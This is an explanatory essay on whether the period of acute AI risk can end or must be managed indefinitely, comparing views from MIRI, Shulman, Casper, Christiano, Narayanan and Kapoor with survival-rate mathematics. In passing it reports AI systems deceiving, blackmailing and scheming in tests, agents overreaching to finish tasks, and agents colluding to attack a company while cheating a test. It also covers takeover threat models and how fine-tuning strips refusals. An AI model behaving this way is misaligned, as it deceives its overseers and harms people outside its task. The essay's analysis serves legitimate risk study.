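# Whether the Period of Acute AI Risk Can End or Must Be Managed Indefinitely

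## What it would mean for the AI risk period to end

The acute risk period is the time during which artificial intelligence could cause an irreversible global catastrophe and nothing yet reliably prevents it. Mostly people who work on extreme risks from AI use the phrase. Calling it a period suggests that it will end, but this is disputed. Humanity might get through it and reach safety, or cheaper computing, spreading know-how and decaying institutions might force people to contain the danger for as long as humanity exists. The disagreement is partly over facts about AI and politics and partly over what "ending" would mean, which a little mathematics can clarify.

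### The phrase and its older relative

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made ending the acute risk period a step in a plan. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that nobody can yet say much about what such a future looks like, so humanity needs a stable period to work that out without hurry, and somebody has to end the acute risk period before the stable one can begin. The order matters because MIRI expects irreversible decisions made under time pressure to go catastrophically wrong. MIRI (2024) still hoped for a project "squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period", but its first objective was now an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

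The idea is older than the worry about AI. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many worlds might develop life, then intelligence, then a science powerful enough to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through what Sagan called the time of perils, while the others perish. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) turned this into the hypothesis that existential risk will stay high for several centuries, then drop to a low level if humanity survives them. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false, and he built a model of how much the value of reducing risk depends on it. In the 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up another of Sagan's images, the astronomer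 in *Contact* who would ask an alien civilization how it survived its "technological adolescence".

Sagan's perils included every dangerous technology. The version now common among people worried about AI is narrower, and it oddly makes AI both the main danger and the way out. As the research group Rethink Priorities describes it, risk is high mainly because of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended, and if humanity builds aligned AI instead, that AI will deal with the other threats too. The group split the case for giving this story overwhelming moral weight into 18 premises and thought it reasonable to assign a low probability to all of them being true. Several of the premises concern ethics, so that low probability is weaker evidence against an end to the danger than it may seem.

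### What the catastrophe would be

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humanity might recover from a severe catastrophe, which would then not count as existential, and that it could also permanently lose control of its own affairs without any single disaster. The total risk is therefore the chance of a severe catastrophe times the chance that humanity never recovers, plus the chance of permanently losing control gradually. "Acute" describes the first of these risks better than the second, but an end to the danger would have to cover both.

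People think AI could do this partly because of how models improve and how they can be copied. Amodei reports that adding training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model) and training tasks has made models predictably better at almost every cognitive skill researchers can measure. Training produces numbers called model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run the model. The hardware that trains a powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it.

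Loss of control is the risk that AI systems will pursue aims nobody intended when people can no longer stop them. Amodei describes training as closer to growing something than to building it, and tests have already found deception, blackmail and scheming. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a further fear that AI will help build much stronger versions of itself before humans understand them.

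People could misuse an AI that does exactly what they ask. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that widely available AI with the skills of a hacker or virologist would make it easier for rogue groups to cause a catastrophe. Amodei adds that a dictator or a company could use obedient AI to seize power.

*Conflict.* Rapid advances could upset the balance of power between states before anyone has the decisive system. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could make war between great powers more likely.

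Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine how likely any of this is, and insiders disagree widely. MIRI expects human extinction if development rushes ahead, while Amodei rejects arguments from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable. The percentages in the next few paragraphs are therefore illustrative, and the conclusions don't depend on the starting figure.

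### The arithmetic of survival

The hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance per year of catastrophe at time t, given that none has happened yet. Over a very short interval dt, the chance of getting through is 1 − h(t)dt. Multiply these chances together for all the intervals between now and some future date T, and the product is the probability of surviving to T:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the area under the hazard curve, or cumulative risk. It can exceed one, so it isn't a probability. If the area approaches a finite number X as T grows, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e⁻ˣ, which may be small but is above zero. If the area grows without limit, the chance goes to zero. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) concludes that catastrophe is certain eventually unless the hazard falls toward zero.

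Falling toward zero is necessary, but it is not enough. Here are three hazards that all start at 1% a year, with t counted in years from now:

| Hazard per year | Survival to 100 years | To 1,000 years | To 10,000 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 37% | 0.0045% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 58% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 1% × 50/(50 + t) | 58% | 22% | 7% | 0 |

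With a constant hazard, cumulative risk is 1 after a century and 10 after a millennium, which leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving the millennium. With the halving hazard, cumulative risk never exceeds 0.01 × 50/ln 2, or about 0.72, so the chance of survival never falls below e^−0.72, or about 0.49. The hazard in the last row also falls every year and approaches zero, but its cumulative risk is half the natural logarithm of (50 + T)/50, which grows without limit, so the chance of survival still approaches zero.

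The last two rows look similar over the first century. Both hazards are exactly 0.5% after fifty years. After a hundred, one is 0.25% and the other is 0.33%, and the chance of having survived that long is nearly the same in both cases. Nobody could measure such small hazards well enough to tell the two apart. Even a century of steadily declining danger would therefore not show that the danger was ending. One would also have to know why the hazard was falling and whether that cause would continue to operate.

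The line between finite and infinite cumulative risk is close to the last row. A hazard that shrinks in proportion to 1/t falls slightly too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite, while one that shrinks as a higher power of 1/t, such as 1/t^1.5, falls fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where the hazard is the product of a technology term, which grows as (1 + t)^k, and a safety term, which shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². The hazard falls continuously for any k below 2, but cumulative risk is finite only when k is below 1. When k is 1 or more, cumulative risk is infinite and the probability of surviving indefinitely is zero, even though safety improves at the same rate. The outcome depends on how quickly safety improves relative to how quickly the danger grows, and much of the factual dispute about AI concerns that comparison.

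"For all time" is a severe standard, since even the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes would fail it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. A constant risk of that size would eventually bring the chance of survival toward zero, but over a thousand years it lowers that chance by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which would hardly count as a time of perils. It is more useful to ask how much risk remains over the period one cares about.

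That gives the period a rough end date. In the halving case, the remaining risk is about 51% at the start and about 1% after three centuries. With the hazard in the table's last row, there is no such date, because the cumulative risk over all future time is 100% from any year onwards.

### Low by itself, or low while people keep working

We can know that the remaining risk is small without knowing what keeps it small. A hill and a Dutch polder may be equally dry on a given day, but the polder lies below sea level and pumps keep it dry.

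An exit is a state in which total remaining risk is small and stays small without special continuing human effort. Under permanent vigilance, risk stays low only while people or institutions keep working to hold it down. The difference would show if efforts such as inspections stopped. Risk would change very little after an exit, but under permanent vigilance it would rise back to the level the technology poses when no one is controlling it.

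This difference can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose institutions hold the hazard at 0.001% a year. If they never fail, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 99%. If they instead fail for twenty years in every two hundred, and the hazard returns to 1% a year during each failure, there are a hundred years of failure in the thousand and the chance of survival drops to about 36%. Almost all of the risk comes from the lapses, so making the other years even safer would hardly help. A world that relies on permanent vigilance would have a lasting chance of survival only if its lapses kept getting rarer, shorter or milder.

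Mathematically, permanent vigilance could still work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a society in which technology keeps making life more dangerous, forever, if policy stays the same. A planner can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. As the society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so it gives up a larger and larger share. If that effect is strong enough, the hazard rises and then falls, fast enough for cumulative risk to be finite. But the risk period never ends, because the hazard would start rising again as soon as the planner stopped tightening policy. The model also assumes that the planner always responds sensibly, which is a lot to expect of real governments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures can overturn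 their results.

### One crossing or a lasting exposure

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which comes from remaining in some condition, from step risk, which comes from making a transition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with asteroids: a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029 because there is an extra year in which one could happen. Step risk doesn't generally increase with the time the transition takes. The entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

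On a survival curve, a state risk appears as a slope and a step risk as a sudden drop. Sandberg (2017) explains in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* that a step multiplies the probability of survival by a fixed fraction. A risky step can therefore be worth taking if it leads to a lower slope. For example, a step might carry an immediate 20% chance of catastrophe but reduce the annual risk from 1% to 0.01%. Staying put would give the better odds of survival for a little over 22 years, but after a century the probability of having survived would be 79% with the step and 37% without it.

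Bostrom (2026) reasons similarly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. He counts only the interests of people now alive, for whom waiting is harmful because some would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The comparison assumes that the operation happens once and leaves the patient much healthier.

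AI risk may not end with a single transition. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but it left a standing danger that has risen and fallen with world politics. Steps can also repeat. If ten developers a year each build a system with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the hazard is about 1% a year, which is the first row of the table. AI is a step risk if getting the first very powerful systems right also makes the later ones safe. It is a state risk if every new entrant with enough chips creates the danger again, even if the people in charge of each launch see it as a one-time transition.

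Some hold that humanity can end the danger permanently by reaching a condition in which the hazard falls quickly toward zero and stays there without active management. Others hold that no such condition exists, so people must manage the danger indefinitely and should build institutions suited to that. A third group wants governments to restrain AI development until stated conditions are met, such as a well-founded understanding of how to control the systems. This position does not require knowing today whether the danger can be ended permanently.

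## The view that the danger can be ended once

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised the possibility that success, like extinction, might be permanent. A civilization that had become advanced and well-ordered enough might be about as unlikely to lose that condition as an extinct species is to come back. Most people who think humanity can end the AI danger once and for all hold some version of this idea, though they differ on what the lasting state would consist of and how much of the work AI would do.

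### Safety that lasts

Bostrom's version depends on what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A world government would be one example, but his essay *What is a Singleton?* defines the term much more broadly. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom then asks how capable a singleton would have to be to last. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, a singleton that was patient and alert to existential risks would need only fairly modest abilities to eventually take over much of the reachable universe. On this view, humanity is probably already intelligent enough to do this but lacks the unity and patience.

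Much here depends on the word "patient." A world order defined as understanding existential risks and having no rivals has already overcome most of what worries people about AI, and the definition does not show how to create one.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord set a looser target called existential security, in which existential risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, a commentary that quotes the book at length, gives Ord's numerical example. If the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth each century after that, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, the risks over all centuries add up to 10%, and the chance of surviving them all is a little over 90%. Ord thinks this decline might not require ever more effort, because knowledge and institutions built now would also lower the risk in later centuries.

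Achieving existential security might not end the need to manage risk. Ord would be satisfied with a civilization that took each new risk seriously and managed it from the start, and such a civilization might have to stay vigilant forever, even as it got better at managing risks. Those who expect the effort itself to end usually expect AI to take it over.

### The first aligned system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at MIRI proposed ending the acute risk period with the first powerful AI that its makers could safely direct. MIRI (2017) expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, to arrive before any other technology that could end the period. A careful project would use its AGI for a small set of science and engineering tasks, producing technology that would remove the danger from everyone else's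 AGI. The project would need tight security, trustworthy leaders and a long enough lead to spend time on safety. Its developers would also have to understand what each part of the system was computing. MIRI didn't believe any such project existed.

MIRI wanted this first system to have only the capabilities it needed, because MIRI expected each extra one to make alignment harder. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrected readers who thought this meant doing as little alignment work as possible. It also explained that the scheme was MIRI's picture of how a good outcome would most plausibly come about, and not, as some people had thought, MIRI's own plan to build AGI.

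Yudkowsky's example of a suitable task is making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells. That would take very advanced technology, but the AI wouldn't need to know what humanity ought to want. People could settle that question later, in the stable period that MIRI hoped would follow.

People around MIRI call a single large intervention of this sort a pivotal act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objects that many people and institutions could achieve the same change through many smaller acts. That would take more coordination, but nobody would have to run such extreme risks. Either way, something has to keep the danger from returning. Destroying every advanced chip in the world, for example, would delay the danger only until new chips were made.

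### Why the risk might approach zero

A 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The discount rate is not zero*, argued that old threats linger, new ones keep appearing and the barriers to using them keep falling. Its estimate was that humanity could expect to last another 8,200 years. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, thought this far too low. Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, gave seven reasons why the risk would probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survived that long:

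- Wealth and technology would protect people against any natural disaster.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would do the same for biological threats.
- Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could live through the nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production would mean short supply chains that could regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space would survive a disaster on any one world.
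- Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and many other threats too.
- Advanced technology would make policies stable. The same AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years, and the world would probably bounce around until it landed in some stable arrangement.

Most of these would help little against a hostile AI, which, unlike an asteroid, could pursue survivors. For AI, the case depends on aligned systems policing misaligned ones and on lasting policies.

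Another forum user doubted that aligned AI could fend off misaligned AI consistently enough, and thought this danger alone might carry an extinction risk of 1–5% a century. Shulman replied that a rogue AI could multiply rapidly today because the Solar System is almost empty and could support trillions of AIs for every living human. Once aligned AIs had filled that space, they would vastly outnumber any newcomer, which would have no special advantage over them. He added that states could renounce wars of mass destruction by treaty and leave enforcement to AI systems they had built or inspected together. Shulman put the remaining risk at roughly one in a million per century, leaving aside the possibility that our world is a simulation that someone might shut down. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe over the next million years would be about 1%.

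This is a good answer to a lone rogue, but a weaker one to a flaw that all the guards share. A trillion copies of one model aren't independent of each other, so a trick that worked on one might work on all of them, and their numbers would then make matters worse.

The claim that the world will bounce around until it settles can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose that an unsettled world has a 10% chance each century of entering a lasting safe state and a 2% chance of catastrophe. It will eventually reach safety with probability 10/(10 + 2), or about 83%. If it also has a 10% chance each century of falling into a lasting tyranny, the probability of safety drops to 10/22, or about 45%. The safe state may also be temporary, in which case reaching it doesn't end the danger. If it lasts a thousand centuries on average before the world becomes unsettled again, and there is no chance of tyranny,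 humanity can expect about five such periods before catastrophe, or half a million years of safety in total.

Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a robust safe state. He adds that the essay's conclusion would require more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach one. At a constant risk of one in a million per century, humanity would survive for a million centuries on average, so even a 1% chance of reaching such a state adds 10,000 centuries to its expected future, compared with the essay's 82. This is right about averages, but the example still leaves a 99% chance that the safe state never comes. Somebody deciding whether AI needs guarding indefinitely should care more about that probability than about the average.

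### How an institution could keep its aims

A ban that lasts for billions of years needs an institution that keeps enforcing it. No human institution has come close, because founders die and their successors have different ideas. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that AGI would remove this limit by making it technically feasible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

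The founders would begin by storing their aims in a digital mind, because a written constitution leaves a lot open to later interpretation. A mind that understood what the founders meant could answer questions they never thought of, and a saved copy would give the same answers in ten thousand years.

The institution would then protect the record by keeping several copies, so that a computer can compare them and correct any that disagrees with the majority. Suppose there are ten copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and the institution replaces lost copies every January. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. Over a trillion years, the chance is about one in a hundred million. This assumes that the copies fail independently. If a single event could destroy them all and had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each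 year, the chance of it happening within the first million years would be 63%.

Even with a perfect record, the institution would need its AI workers to act on it. They would have to learn about new circumstances, and their goals might drift as they learned. Whatever goals today's models have are spread through the same weights as their knowledge, so engineers can't protect them as they could protect a separate file. The institution could get around this by regularly restarting its workers from saved versions, giving difficult cases to newly restored copies, and having many systems check one another's decisions.

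Finally, the institution would need enough force to stay in power. AI police and soldiers that stayed loyal would rule out a coup, and if the institution also held most of the world's economic and military power, no outsider could overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opposition could then interrupt it. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He still thought a society could stay stable for billions of years if enough of it were digital, because whoever wanted stability could roll back any change.

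This shows only that such an institution is possible if AI faithfully does what its builders intend, the founders agree on what to preserve, and no rival has comparable strength. The institution would count as an exit from the period of acute risk even though the guarding never stopped, because machines would do the guarding and people could forget about it.

### Five conditions for a lasting regime

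In 2022, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper listed what a lasting regime would need. By a regime he meant whoever controls the most powerful AI, whether people, machines or both. It must be exclusive, keeping out anyone who would cause havoc with the technology. It must be benevolent, and stable enough not to decay or be overthrown. It must also solve alignment for its own systems and be able to survive disasters. By 2025, Casper was describing AI safety work as a never-ending institutional challenge.

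If each condition had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. But they aren't independent. Aligned AI of the kind Shulman imagines would help keep rivals out and help people recover from disasters, and the methods in *AGI and lock-in* are meant to provide stability. Exclusivity, stability and resilience therefore all depend on alignment, and if it failed, all three could fail too.

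The view is also furthest from present experience on alignment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into an incident at OpenAI, found that hundreds of AI agents had banded together to attack another company while looking for ways to cheat on a test. A permanent AI police force would need to be far more reliable than that. METR's *June 2026 progress report* had found that agents routinely deceived or overreached to complete hard tasks, but METR knew of none taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. These findings don't rule out better systems later. Soares thinks failure at alignment is by far the most likely outcome, so one can believe that the danger could be ended once without expecting it to happen.

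### Who would found it

Some versions of the view rely on humanity growing wiser. Sagan thought the danger came from power growing faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that civilization as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this "thin on details". Neither Sagan nor Ord says much about why wisdom should increase greatly, or how that would cut risk by the enormous factor the view requires. Thorstad uses unity as an example. A country with 5% of the world's people looks after only that share of those at risk, so merging all countries into one could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to its government, and the risk would have to fall by a far larger factor.

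Wisdom would also have to grow quickly. At the pessimistic 20% risk per century that Thorstad uses, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, but the chance of surviving ten is 11%.

Thorstad's sum only counts constituents, so it probably understates the benefit of unity. Countries take risks with AI partly because they fear that a rival will get there first, and a united world would have no rival. His objection still weakens Ord's version, which needs people and their institutions to change a great deal, but it does less damage to Shulman's, which relies on machines for patience. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper. His doubts about wisdom therefore don't address the main argument for an exit.

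Making an institution benevolent is harder than making it stable, because the methods that hold its aims fixed work equally well for cruel or foolish aims. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among several developments that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could fix the course of the future for a very long time. A regime that ended extinction risk by making a tyranny permanent would itself be an existential catastrophe.

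Soares replies that whoever ends the acute risk period should decide as little else as possible. In his view, they should stop the world from destroying itself, then hand the larger decisions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. He expects people capable of solving alignment to see the need for this restraint, and says that the serious researchers he knows already do. Their views are weak evidence of how anyone would behave with that much power, and the people who solve alignment may not be the ones who control the result.

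In a narrower version of the reply, the founders lock in only a ban on catastrophic AI and leave everything else open to revision. They would still have to decide whether later generations could repeal the ban. If repeal were possible, safety would depend on every generation choosing to keep the ban, which would again require permanent vigilance. If repeal were impossible, any mistake in the wording, such as a definition of dangerous AI that also forbade something harmless and valuable, would last as long as the machines enforcing it.

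## The view that the danger must be managed for ever

Stephen Casper doubts that anyone will be strong enough to impose a permanent ban. In the 2025 essay *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, he reasons that if humanity survives highly transformative AI, either one coalition will monopolize the technology worldwide or the technology will spread. He expects it to spread, because existing power structures resist overthrow and transformative technologies have consistently spread once developed. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but it did not gain control of the world.

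That is only one case, and a lead in AI might matter more than a lead in nuclear weapons because a country could use its AI to extend the lead. Casper's two outcomes also largely leave out the possibility that a few rival governments will each hold the technology and try to keep it from everyone else, roughly as has happened with nuclear weapons.

### If the technology spreads

If Casper is right that powerful AI will spread, some of the people who hold it will be reckless or malicious. Better alignment methods won't remove this danger, because an aligned system does what its operator wants. Casper argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if the combined effects of many systems could not cause a catastrophe. He uses nuclear technology to show that good engineering doesn't guarantee safety. Reactors and warheads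 work about as reliably as their owners want, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons.

Some made-up numbers show how this could affect the hazard rate. Suppose twenty organizations hold dangerous AI, and each has a 0.02% chance per year of catastrophically losing control of it and a 0.03% chance of using it to cause a catastrophe. The total hazard is about 1% a year. Perfect alignment would remove the first risk and cut the total to 0.6%. If the number of holders then grew to a hundred, the hazard would be about 3%, three times what it was before alignment was solved.

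This calculation assumes that nobody can stop a holder who tries to cause harm. If ninety-nine responsible holders could reliably stop the hundredth, spreading the technology might make the world safer. Casper's argument therefore holds only if attackers keep some advantage over defenders.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives reasons to think the danger may have to be managed for ever. He locates it in the power that superhuman AI would confer, whether or not any system goes rogue. Knowledge deep enough to be very useful also tends to reveal ways of doing great harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both modern medicine and the atomic bomb. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can cheaply undo the training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available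 model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nothing guarantees that every cheap weapon has an equally cheap defense. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody yet knows of a cheap technology that could end humanity, but Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that there is one to discover.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on Casper's essay that governance matters but objected that the essay gave alignment too little weight. He argued that without a solution to alignment, the method that spreads will produce powerful minds that don't care whether people live, and using it will be profitable. People may ignore good safety practices, but somebody still has to invent them, just as a virus laboratory's poor precautions don't show that high-containment laboratories were a waste of effort.

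Casper replied that existing alignment methods are more likely than not good enough. That claim was bold in 2025 and looks less plausible since the attack by OpenAI's agents that METR investigated. But the case for permanent management doesn't depend on it, because misuse would remain dangerous even after someone had solved alignment.

### What solving alignment would buy

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a more general version of the argument nine years earlier. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) accepts that solving AI control (roughly what others call alignment) is just "delaying the inevitable" need for global coordination. If humanity learns to govern destructive technology before dangerous AI arrives, nobody will build the unsafe kind. If humanity never learns, some later technology will do the damage anyway. Work on control makes a difference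 in the remaining case, where humanity learns after AI arrives but before the next destructive technology.

He put this into symbols in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk. Let P₁ be the probability that the world coordinates before it builds AI that would be catastrophic without a solution to control. Let P₂ be the probability that it coordinates before the next destructive technology. If AI were the last danger, solving control would add 1 − P₁ to the chance of a good outcome, because it would prevent catastrophe in every case where the world hadn't coordinated in time. With another danger ahead, it adds only P₂ − P₁. If P₁ is 20% and P₂ is 60%, the benefit falls from 80 percentage points to 40.

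Christiano argued that the benefit would fall by no more than half, as it does in this example. This implies that a world which had failed to coordinate before AI would have at least an even chance of coordinating afterwards, before the next danger struck. Wei Dai thought this much too confident. Christiano had argued only that AI could help with coordination as much as it helped with making destructive technology, and it is hard to derive a figure of one half from that.

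Wei Dai also pointed out that some problems don't give everyone the same reason to cooperate. Almost any AI, aligned or not, would want to prevent a weapon that could destroy everything. But an aligned AI may have to wait while slow humans work out how it can safely improve itself or merge with another AI. An unaligned AI has no reason to join a pact to wait, and can use the delay to get ahead. Another participant replied that unaligned AIs might also need time to work out complicated values of their own. Perhaps some would, but a permanent peace requires that nearly all of them do. Dai's point also weakens Shulman's picture of aligned AIs that vastly outnumber any rogue, since numbers help less if the majority must keep pausing to consult people.

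In 2022, Casper listed five conditions for a lasting regime, and Christiano commented that the problem wasn't distinctively about AI. He argued that if technology keeps making irreversible destruction easier, people need a way of governing themselves that can cope with that. In his view, solving alignment would give them an unknown amount of time before something else went wrong, and the longer that took, the more politics could change. Casper answered that many of the tools, such as auditing models and controlling the supply of chips, are still specific to AI.

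Christiano thinks a general solution is conceivable. As an illustration, he described a world in which a single agency had sole access to all technology invented after 1950. The agency would guard factories and data centers, and would need to watch only for groups of hundreds of people trying to build a parallel industry. When some readers called this a nightmare, Christiano replied that he had said people could imagine such a world, not that they should try to create it. Even if the agency were tolerable, someone would have to keep it running for as long as outsiders could rebuild what it guarded.

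### Defenses outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favor continuing to manage AI's risks, but they are much less worried about superintelligence. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a transformative technology that will spread through the economy only as fast as organizations can change. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They also think governments can't restrict powerful AI to a few actors, because the know-how is already widespread and costs keep falling.

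Narayanan and Kapoor would rely instead on resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. The main defenses would sit downstream of the AI model, at the points an attack has to pass through. A model asked for a persuasive email can't detect whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, but a mail filter, a browser warning or a well-trained employee may still catch the theft. Against bioweapons, they would concentrate on how materials are bought and screened.

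Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help on almost any view of AI. Others, such as the open release of models, would help if AI remains a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

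A simple calculation gives this approach some support. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack, and that three independent defenses each stop 90% of the attempts that reach them. One attempt in a thousand succeeds, so the risk of a successful attack is about 1% a year. If attempts rose tenfold, adding a fourth defense of the same quality would keep the risk at about that level. But this works only if the defenses fail independently, and an attacker whose AI finds a flaw they all share gets past every one. A risk of 1% a year is also too high to accept for long, so the defenses would have to improve faster than the attacks.

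Resilience also depends on surviving the first failure. A hospital that loses its files to a computer virus can restore them and buy better software, but after extinction no one would be left to learn from the mistake. Nielsen grants that fixing problems as they arise has worked for thousands of innovations, and he expects it to work well for AI in the short term. But he thinks that over a longer period AI's abilities may jump too quickly for institutions to keep up.

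In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors can monitor, so restrictions would constantly erode and governments would have to keep tightening them. If restriction were the main defense, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had neglected other defenses would suffer more.

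Some advocates of permanent management acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it takes new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is a fair account of American politics, but it counts against their remedy. Permanent management would require competent ordinary policymaking in every decade, and by their account the United States currently lacks it.

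Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say they don't know what will come after the world they describe. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology framework only up to a break with past patterns, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take that possibility seriously enough to make measuring it a research priority. They still expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want resilience to become central. These positions support managing AI risk for the foreseeable future, which is a weaker claim than that it must be managed for ever.

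### A problem with no solved state

*Non-termination*, a short essay from 2026, makes the stronger claim that the danger must be managed for ever. It holds that law, science and economies never finish adapting, and that AI belongs to a system of this kind, so any safeguard will decay as the system adapts around it. People start approving things they no longer examine, regulators give way to economic pressure, and overseers come to see decisions the way the AI frames them.

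The essay lists what people should observe if this is right:

- Alignment methods work at first but need continual revision.
- Oversight gradually becomes symbolic.
- People defer more and more to the way AI systems frame decisions.
- Regulation and institutions drift under pressure from the system.
- The safety problem never feels solved, only stabilized for a while.

Durable alignment mechanisms that maintained themselves without continual adaptation would weaken the claim.

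The listed observations don't separate the rival views well. Someone who expected alignment to be fully solved in 2060 would also expect plenty of revision, and no feeling of having finished, until then. The essay also infers too quickly that the danger will never end because the process won't. Mathematicians keep revising the foundations of their field without threatening anyone, and a technology can keep changing forever while its hazard falls to zero.

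The contrary observation is a better test. The AI-run institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described would come close to providing it, but nobody has built one. That fits *Non-termination*, but we would also expect it this early if a lasting solution were possible.

### Whether smarter institutions would end the struggle

Another commenter on Casper's 2025 essay thought it projected present-day politics too far into the future. The commenter argued that if people manage to control or align AI far more capable than themselves, institutions will change too, as they did with the internet and widespread democracy, and that being smarter solves most coordination problems. The commenter therefore expected a pivotal period of a few decades at most, in which humanity hands control to a successor, perhaps aligned AI or people with enhanced minds. After that, people alive today will have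 little influence, so the challenge facing them is finite.

Casper answered that the crux was whether AI would become so powerful and deeply integrated that normal institutions would inevitably lose control, or should lose it, to a small regime. He thought this unlikely, and warned that people could use the belief to justify harmful actions. The commenter replied that the argument didn't involve a small regime, and that smarter institutions could solve coordination problems honestly and probably with less harm than people had done in the past. Casper apologized for seeming to suggest that the commenter wanted humanity to lose control, but he didn't address the claim about coordination.

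That claim is only partly convincing. Intelligence helps when two sides misjudge each other or can't find terms that suit them both. It helps less when each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, because even brilliant rivals may then both cheat. They would also need a way to bind themselves, such as the jointly inspected AI enforcers that Shulman proposes. Even if the handover goes well, it shows only that present-day humans will no longer be the ones managing the danger. Their successors might be safe, or they might have to manage it forever.

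Several of the remaining disagreements are factual, including how long a leading group could keep dangerous AI from everyone else and whether responsible holders could stop a malicious one after the technology had spread. Casper and the commenter also disagree about whether much greater intelligence would let rivals make agreements that hold. Casper and Byrnes disagree about how hard it will be to align systems far more capable than today's, but even an easy solution would leave the dispute open, because it would give a terrorist a more dependable tool as well as making accidents rarer.

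## The view that restraint should last until stated conditions are met

People who disagree about whether humanity can ever end the danger can still support the same conditional halt to AI development, because a halt would give them time to prepare to end the danger if that is possible and to build better institutions if it is not.

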